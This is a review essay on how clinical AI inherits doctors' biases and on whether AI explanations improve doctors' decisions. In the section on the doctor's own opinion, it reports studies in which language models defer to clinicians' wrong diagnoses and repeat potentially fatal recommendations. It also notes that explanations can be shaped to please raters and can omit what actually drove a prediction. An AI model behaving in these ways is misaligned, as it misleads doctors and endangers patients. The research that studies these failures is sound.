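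Even a label as objective as whether a test found a blocked artery depends on doctors' judgment, because results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses it in symbols. The developer wants P(Y=1 | X), the probability of disease given the recorded findings X, but the model learns something closer to P(Y=1 | X, D=1), where D=1 means that the doctor decided to test.

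In the invented numbers below, two groups of patients have the same true risk of a blockage, but doctors test the group with chest pain far more readily.

| | Chest pain | Nausea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a blockage | 40 | 40 |
| Patients tested | 500 | 100 |
| Blockages found | 35 | 20 |
| True risk | 4% | 4% |
| Risk learned from tested patients only | 7% | 20% |
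| Risk learned if the untested count as healthy | 3.5% | 2% |

A model trained only on the tested patients would rate nausea as almost three times as dangerous as chest pain, because doctors tested only the nauseous patients who looked worst. A model trained on all patients, with the untested ones counted as healthy, would rate nausea as little more than half as dangerous as chest pain. This second model inherits the doctors' bias. Doctors rarely looked for blockages in patients with nausea, so the data seem to show that these patients rarely have them.

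Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that developers can't solve the problem by filling in the missing test results from similar patients who were tested, because doctors also act on information that isn't in the record. In the heart study, for example, electrocardiograms were missing from the records of many patients.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) warns that if the developer measures accuracy only on patients with known results, the figure may be wrong for everyone else the hospital will use the model on.

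The gaps in the labels can also differ by race. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that Florida doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. Suppose each group has 100 strokes, and doctors miss 20 in Black patients and 10 in the others. The initial diagnoses would then include 80 strokes in Black patients and 90 in the others, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk in Black patients by more. Researchers can often tell afterwards whether a patient had a stroke, even if the first doctor missed it, but for many diseases missed cases are never recorded.

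### The medical record

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn only from findings that someone wrote down. A doctor who suspects that a young woman's chest pain comes from anxiety may not ask whether it spreads to her arm. The record then has a blank where another patient's has "spreads to the right arm". A program that reads blanks as "no" will lower its estimate of her risk, even though the doctor never asked about her arm.

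Records also contain traces of what doctors suspected. The number of times nurses recorded a patient's vital signs was an important input to the Queensland models of deterioration, and an order for a troponin test is informative before the result arrives because it shows that a doctor was worried. Such inputs can improve a prediction, but a doctor who consults the model for a second opinion may get an answer that partly reflects their own suspicions.

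Doctors usually write their notes after forming an opinion, and a case presentation is partly an argument for it. The notes may therefore include more of the findings that support the diagnosis than of those that count against it, and some entries are mistakes. In *Errors in the EMR*, Morreim (2025) calls errors in electronic medical records an under-recognised hazard for AI in healthcare.

Collecting more records won't necessarily help. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but if most doctors neglect the same question, a million records will have the same gap as a thousand.

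### Text, and the order of findings

Language models learn from books, articles and websites, including medical textbooks and case reports, and some developers add clinical notes. If doctors' habits of thought show in their writing, a language model could learn those habits along with the medicine. Researchers test for this by giving models the kinds of cases that mislead doctors.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 cases based on published reports, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the findings were enough to identify the correct diagnosis. When the researchers shuffled only the findings before that point, the outcome changed 29% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

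Part of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since language models often answer the same question differently on a second try. The outcome also counted as changed if a model gave an answer in one order but not in the other. Among pairs that reached the marked point in both orders, the models gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities, so the order seems to have affected their actions more than their probability estimates.

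Models also committed to an answer too early, and the smallest one did so in 99% of cases. Letting seven of the models reason at length before responding made this worse. With the extra reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early commitment rose from 25% to 97% of cases, and its accuracy when it answered fell from 71% to 29%.

Feng and colleagues inserted a misleading finding into 318 cases, pointing weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. When the finding appeared near the start of a case, the strong version reduced the models' accuracy by up to 27 percentage points compared with the weak one. The models' extra belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after they had seen all the genuine findings. Similarly, an early distraction badly misled the Rotterdam residents in complex cases. Unlike the residents, the models could still be misled late in a case, when they already had enough evidence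 for the correct diagnosis.

Genuine findings can cause the same trouble. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), an important laboratory result could make a model answer immediately if it appeared early in the conversation. When the question came at the end, saving such results for later turns helped prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23%.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the facts changed a diagnostic score by 26 points across 100 cases. But the score appears to reward models for reaching the diagnosis early, and any reasoner would reach it later if the most useful facts came last.

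### The patient's race, sex and income

Doctors treat pain differently depending on a patient's race and sex, which gives researchers a specific bias to look for in AI. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence. American doctors give racial and ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about how Black people's bodies differ from White people's, and these trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. In an emergency department study, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

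The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and sex. Both came out before developers routinely trained models on human feedback, so the result shows that a model can learn such differences from text but is weak evidence about current systems. Commercial models in 2023 still repeated debunked claims about race, and GPT-4 wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients.

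In their own test, Young and Matthews gave 56 cases of pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several models from late 2026. Versions of each case differed only in the patient's race and sex, which some versions stated outright and others implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

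When the researchers corrected only within each configuration, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men. The results for opioids were less precise than those for pain ratings, so they can't rule out moderate differences. The panel also left out the most capable commercial models.

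The study shows how easily a researcher could mistake noise for prejudice. One model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of pairs when it received the same question twice. When the patient's identity differed between the two questions, the figure was 19%. The 17% is the *noise floor*, and only a difference above it can be evidence of bias. Another model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of that difference came from one of the two names used for White men, Greg Baker. A study with one name per group could have reported the effect of that name as a racial bias.

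In a pilot, the researchers included each patient's own pain score, and two of the four models repeated it every time. Such a test could miss a bias that appears only when a model has to estimate the pain without that score.

Other recent studies have found large differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often directed Black and homeless patients towards urgent care or invasive procedures.

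*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their advice varied with the patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. Advice can vary even when patients don't state their identity. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), chatbots inferred ethnicity from a person's wording and applied different standards when advising whether to seek medical help.

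These results are compatible with those on pain, because the studies asked for different decisions and varied different patient characteristics. A model may rate everyone's pain alike and still send too many gay patients for a psychiatric assessment. The results only partly fit the idea that models inherit doctors' biases. Favouring rich patients for scans looks like a familiar inequality in medicine. Sending Black patients to urgent care more often doesn't match doctors' record of undertreating them, though it could be harmful in another way.

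### Rewarding explanations that doctors like

An AI can also learn to give biased explanations without making biased diagnoses. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the first step is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

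Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Two explanations of the same correct diagnosis might begin differently, one with chest pain and the other with an old kidney test. If 70% of doctors prefer the one that begins with chest pain, its score has to be higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to match their choices. The formula doesn't include which finding influenced the diagnosis, so a model that relied mainly on the kidney test would still score higher by mentioning the chest pain first.

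A developer can also introduce doctors' biases into the explanations without training, by trying several formats and keeping the one doctors rate highest. In both cases, the explanations confirm the doctors' habits and leave out the finding they tend to neglect, even though the model used it.

The evidence for this route is indirect. Learning from doctors' explanations can help models, as it helped those that Wu and colleagues trained on case reports. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' tendency to agree with people to training that suits consumers rather than doctors, but its experiments didn't test training methods.

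A person's identity can also influence a model without appearing in its stated reasons, as the hints did in the tests of faithfulness. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models that helped patients choose a doctor responded to the doctors' demographics and position in the list, but never gave either as a reason. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found something similar in two older models that made predictions about drug safety. After the researchers excluded every case in which a model cited the person's identity, its accuracy still varied with identity. Reading the explanations would therefore not have been enough to find the bias.

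### The doctor's own opinion

Even a model with no bias from its training can adopt one from a doctor's assessment that it reads. Lopez and colleagues used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test 21 variants of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. The researchers then gave it the same case with a clinician's assessment and an instruction to do its own analysis.

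When an expert's assessment included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, which the researchers could not separate from better reasoning. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely, with GPT-4o losing 30 points and the best variant of Gemini 3 Pro losing none.

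The misleading assessments also recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, and expert clinicians rated how much harm each could do. Of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high, repeated 11%.

In another experiment, a clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a change in the model's diagnosis, treated as a finding, suggests that the clinician is right.

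| Model | Gave in when the clinician was right | Gave in when the clinician was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 80B, with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

The ratios are rough because the two columns come from different cases. Still, a doctor who persuades GPT-4o learns almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is correct. Agreement from GPT-5 with extended reasoning is stronger evidence, but that model also rejected most of the correct arguments.

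Giving a rationale did not always make a clinician's wrong diagnosis more persuasive. The basic version of GPT-5 accepted a wrong diagnosis 46% of the time when it came with a supporting rationale, compared with 17% for a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse, accepting 43% with a rationale and 74% without one, which is the pattern Linzmayer and Elhadad found.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but the remedies don't depend on a particular model. The doctor can ask for the AI's opinion before giving their own. Beginning the clinician's assessment with a statement of uncertainty also helped. In GPT-5, this restored the correct diagnoses lost to a misleading assessment and kept the benefit of expert input. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps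 from 32% to 5% on average, though it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

If an AI repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis and the doctor accepts and records it, that record may become a training label for a later model. The doctor's mistake would then look like two independent opinions that agree.

### When is a shared error inherited?

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) raise the usual concern in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* that models trained on human data risk inheriting existing disparities in healthcare. But a model and a doctor can make the same mistake for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

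*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* found that being first on the list helped a doctor as much as charging $11 less per visit. A companion study of travel recommendations found the same kind of preference for the first option. A model with that preference in both fields probably didn't learn it from doctors, so cleaning up its medical training data might not remove it.

Models may also commit to a diagnosis too early for a different reason than doctors do. Feng and colleagues found that models still working on a case when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so those models had much of the necessary knowledge. In the research on doctors, by contrast, lack of knowledge seemed to be an important reason for being misled. Haste also seems an unlikely cause of the models' errors, because giving them longer to reason made them commit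 sooner.

Some models show the opposite bias from people. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* found that models modestly favoured female and minority doctors, whereas studies of human patients have found that patients discount them. The paper suggests that training for fairness may have gone too far. The six differences favouring Black patients in the pain study could have a similar cause, but nobody has tested this.

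Before calling an error inherited, a researcher should therefore check that it exceeds the model's noise floor and is in the same direction as the doctors' error. An unusual error is better evidence of inheritance than a common one. If a model trained on the Plymouth GPs' prescriptions treated smoking as a reason not to prescribe the drug, inheritance would be the obvious explanation, because smoking raises the risk that the drug is meant to reduce. The most convincing test is to train the same kind of model on the same patients with a different label and see whether the error goes away.

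### Learning from patients' pain

Research on knee arthritis came close to that test. Radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray using a standard scale, but Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Some researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley investigated this. The team trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported, instead of the radiologist's grade. A network trained on the grades would have learned to overlook whatever the radiologists overlooked. This one could use anything in the image that was associated with pain.

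The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the average difference were 10 points on a pain scale, about 9 points would remain between patients with the same grade, but fewer than 6 between patients with the same prediction. Much of the supposedly unexplained pain therefore had visible signs in the knee that the standard scale had missed. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

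The patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all the Black patients but kept the number of X-rays the same, the network predicted pain less well and explained less of the racial difference in pain. More than half of that difference also remained unexplained. Reported pain is an imperfect label, since it can depend on things that no X-ray shows.

A label can also be biased when it doesn't come from doctors' judgments. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes an algorithm that used patients' future healthcare costs as a measure of how much care they needed. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so a Black patient with $5,000 in costs was on average sicker than a White patient with the same costs. The algorithm therefore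 underestimated Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer likewise argues in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* that before asking how well an AI predicts heart attacks, we need to know which variable it predicts, such as a raised troponin or a change on the electrocardiogram.

In the knee study, the network did better than the standard scale because it used features that the scale leaves out, and radiologists may have no names for them. An explanation modelled on doctors' reasoning and limited to radiologists' usual terms would be easy to follow, but it would omit these features, which the network had learned from the patients.

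## Do explanations help doctors make better decisions?

Studies of AI explanations measure at least four outcomes: whether doctors like an explanation, whether they say they trust the system, whether they accept its advice when the advice is right, and whether they reject it when it is wrong. Only the last two affect patients directly, and an explanation that improves one can worsen the other.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 patients. The invented figures below compare three versions of its display, on the assumption that a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the right diagnosis and a doctor who rejects correct advice makes a wrong one.

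| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right about 80 patients | 76 | 80 | 88 |
| Right decisions if the AI is right about 60 patients | 72 | 65 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation helps somewhat when the AI is right about 80 patients but does harm when it is right about 60. It would rank first in both cases in a study that used only correct advice, because the doctors would have no mistakes to accept.

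### What doctors like and trust

Doctors seem to like explanations that fit their reasoning. For *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, researchers interviewed radiologists who had tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer has spread. They said they were more likely to adopt any of the versions with explanations than one without, and their trust depended heavily on whether the explanations fit clinical reasoning. But many felt the two more detailed kinds of explanation weren't worth the effort of interpreting them.

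A clinical style can also affect what doctors do. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came with no explanation, with SHAP scores, or with a clinical explanation, and they accepted it most readily with the clinical explanation. This is some of the most direct support for having an AI explain itself as a doctor would, but it shows only that such explanations increase acceptance, and the persuasive explanation in the table would also do well on that measure.

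In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, choosing from three options. An AI's reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did affect everything else:

- highlighted text earned the most trust, although the researchers had predicted it would earn the least;
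- decision trees took the least mental effort;
- flowcharts took the longest to use.

The doctors had little room to improve, since they were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable. Harder cases might have shown an effect on accuracy. Still, a hospital that chose between these layouts by asking about trust would have picked the highlighted text without evidence that it improved diagnoses.

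Helpfulness ratings can also fail to reflect real differences in accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated three kinds of AI output about equally helpful, although the groups using them differed in accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

### How much does an explanation add to good advice?

Much of an AI's benefit may come from its advice rather than its explanations. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

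Predictions without explanations helped even more in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's prediction. Adding explanations made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose, but they were doing the task for the third time, so practice may have been the reason.

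*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports more favourable results from a larger trial. Radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

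*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that correct predictions with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. At that rate, a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI would be right 88% of the time. But this comparison combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it can't show how much the annotations added. Readers rated predictions with annotations as slightly more useful than those without.

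The trial also found that ignoring correct advice did more harm overall than following wrong advice, partly because the AI was usually right. With 50 scans, a reader receives 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. Rejecting a tenth of the correct ones causes four errors, while accepting three tenths of the wrong ones causes three. If the AI were right only half the time, the same habits would cause two or three errors from rejecting correct predictions and seven or eight from accepting wrong ones.

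### When the advice is wrong

A common argument for explanations is that they let doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure.

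According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician judged two cases without AI, to measure their normal accuracy, and then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians (226, according to The Hospitalist) also saw an explanation, which marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

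Jabbour and colleagues report that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians the areas the AI had marked did little to reverse that loss. With effects of this size, an AI would lower accuracy overall once more than about 28% of its predictions were biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So a doctor can look at evidence that a model is using the wrong information and still follow its advice.

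The form of the explanation may be part of the problem. A mark over a bone shows a doctor which area influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out that the model was responding to bone density and that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. A written explanation could make both points explicit. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

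Explanations in sentences don't guarantee that doctors will catch errors, either. Qazi and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

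One of these cases shows how easy some errors were to check. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, an immune disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. As evidence, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had not been given.

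| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The reasoning score covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. The second group's average probably understates the effect of a planted error, because half of that group's cases had none. If those physicians scored 84.9% on the three accurate cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the other three, which is 23 points lower.

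In the trial, a written argument, training and freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect the group from the AI's mistakes. The averages don't show how many physicians noticed the missing electromyogram. Bihorac points out that the trial also can't show how much the course helped, since everyone had taken it. The trial didn't compare advice with and without an explanation.

Spitzer's experiment suggests that doctors may pay more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasons for it. When radiologists were given step-by-step explanations, they accepted a correct diagnosis 91% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94% of the time if it contained an error. Overlooking an error in the explanation doesn't harm the patient when the diagnosis is correct, but doctors who regularly overlook such errors can hardly use explanations to detect wrong diagnoses.

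### Learning from patients' results

Doctors who miss an error might still discover it by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

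| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effect (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
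| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians thought the drug worked better in the patients the AI had labelled sensitive. In the second, they also thought a useless drug worked.

The way the physicians used the drug made the first mistake harder to correct. In Experiment 1, the average physician withheld it from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and so had almost nobody to compare with the rest. This is another form of the selective labels problem. But a lack of comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because in Experiment 2 the average physician treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which was enough for a rough comparison, and still rated the drug at 47 instead of 0.

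Following the labels was understandable at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients and the instructions didn't describe how reliable the AI was. Real doctors would have a medical history and some knowledge of the disease. No explanation appeared on the screen, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. A doctor who expresses doubts about AI may therefore rely on it as much as an enthusiast does, so asking doctors whether they trust an AI may not show how much they rely on it.

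### Doctors and patients

People without medical training have fewer ways to check an AI's reasons and seem easier to mislead. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin disease. Polished explanations could convince people of a wrong diagnosis. This effect was much weaker, but still present, in those with clinical training.

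According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians in the study did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. This suggests that more explanation isn't always better, though a skin image may leave less to explain than a complicated medical history.

Patients and doctors may also want different things from an explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied than the physicians with *counterfactual* explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach another conclusion. For the man with chest pain, such an explanation might be that the AI would have called a heart attack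 unlikely if his troponin had been normal.

The imaging review found a similar preference in an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that score or mark the inputs. Both results concern how people respond to an explanation, and a more satisfying explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. An explanation written for a doctor may also be a poor one for a patient, who can't judge whether the troponin outweighs everything else on the list.

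### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

The best evidence for showing advice early comes from lists of possible diagnoses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 British GPs saw actors playing patients in a simulated surgery. Each GP saw six patients using the usual computer system and, on a later day, six others using a new tool. As soon as the GP typed in why the patient had come, the tool showed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses, grouped by how common they were.

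| | Usual system | With early suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Certainty about the diagnosis (0 to 10) | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Symptoms and signs coded per patient | 1.6 | 12.4 |

The GPs did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer with the tool. The session with the tool always came second, but practice probably doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy didn't improve significantly from one patient to the next within either session. With the tool, the GPs also had to enter symptoms during the consultation, which most had previously left until the end. Entering them earlier may have helped as much as the list did.

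Kostopoulou and others then tried to find out why such lists work, and got a less encouraging answer. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), GPs read a short description of a patient, wrote down a diagnosis and rated their certainty. Some then saw a list of suggested diagnoses, which the researchers expected to make them less certain and more willing to change their minds.

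In the first experiment, with 194 GPs, the list had no significant effect on either. In the second, 248 GPs could request further findings, which the researchers had designed to be neutral. GPs who had seen the list rated these findings as more supportive of their first diagnosis. This looks like information distortion, which the list seemed to strengthen.

The researchers suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured when they found it. So in a third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis. They compared GPs who had started with that diagnosis and measured how many later changed their answer:

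- 9.4% when the list included their diagnosis;
- 18.9% when the list left it out;
- 18.0% when there was no list.

The difference between the two lists was significant. But the researchers recruited the GPs for the third experiment separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Since the extra findings were neutral, keeping the first diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The GPs' initial certainty mattered more consistently than the list. Those who felt surer asked for fewer findings, rated them as more supportive and changed their diagnosis less often.

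These results don't necessarily contradict those from the simulated consultations, where the list appeared before the GP had recorded any diagnosis. In the later experiments, the GP had already written down a diagnosis and rated it numerically, which Kourtidis and colleagues suggest may have made the GPs less willing to change it. The simulated consultations were also much more realistic and gave GPs more chances to ask about an alternative that the list had suggested.

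Asking doctors to form an opinion before they consult an AI is nevertheless a popular safeguard. Brode recommends this in a review that Bihorac cites. HospiMedica reports that explanations in the skin study increased people's reliance on the AI when people saw them before making their own assessment.

Trials haven't yet shown that this improves diagnosis. Bihorac describes two:

- In a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 physicians worked through written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when they did, which was not a significant difference.
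- In the other, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the AI's answers did differ depending on who went first. The AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first. Some of that agreement was probably copying, as in the experiments of Lopez and colleagues.

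An AI could also ask for the doctor's reasons without giving any of its own. Bihorac describes a study of Chinese medical students, some of whom used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of these students solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result rests on a single case and on only 389 of the 496 students randomly assigned. The study concerns what students learn, not how well doctors diagnose while using an AI, but it suggests that receiving an explanation can be less useful than having to give one.

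Much of the conflict over timing may come from treating different kinds of advice as the same. An early list of 20 possible diseases reminds a GP of something to ask about, whereas an early argument for one disease gives the GP a conclusion to accept. Most of these results are consistent with showing the possibilities first and the AI's conclusion only after the doctor has reached one, but none of the trials tested that combination.

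### Has anyone tested a doctor's order?

None of the trials described here compared two orders of explanation by giving doctors the same advice, some correct and some wrong, with the same supporting findings, once in the order a doctor would use and once in another order. Spitzer and colleagues came closest. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

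| | Single diagnosis, little or no explanation | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Correct diagnosis accepted, with a correct explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted, with a wrong explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |

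The differential diagnosis listed five diseases from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. Doctors use this format to avoid premature closure, but the radiologists who saw it accepted far more wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering diseases that are not on it. The early lists for GPs may have worked better because they were three or four times as long and gave no arguments for a preferred diagnosis.

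But GPT-4's diagnoses differed between the formats. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a differential diagnosis and in four when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists may also have agreed with a wrong answer because the case was hard and they would have made the same mistake alone.

The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. In a statistical analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step explanations. That advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step explanations and 96% with differential diagnoses. This second comparison controls for GPT-4's accuracy more directly, but it leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help could have mattered most.

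It is also unclear which format was more like a doctor's. The differential diagnosis copied the way doctors compare diseases. But in the example that Spitzer and colleagues published, the step-by-step explanation covered a 59-year-old woman's symptoms, then her scans, then her history, much like a loosely organised case presentation. It also had a heading called "Pathological Confirmation", although the case included no tissue result. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against presenting an explanation in the order a doctor would.

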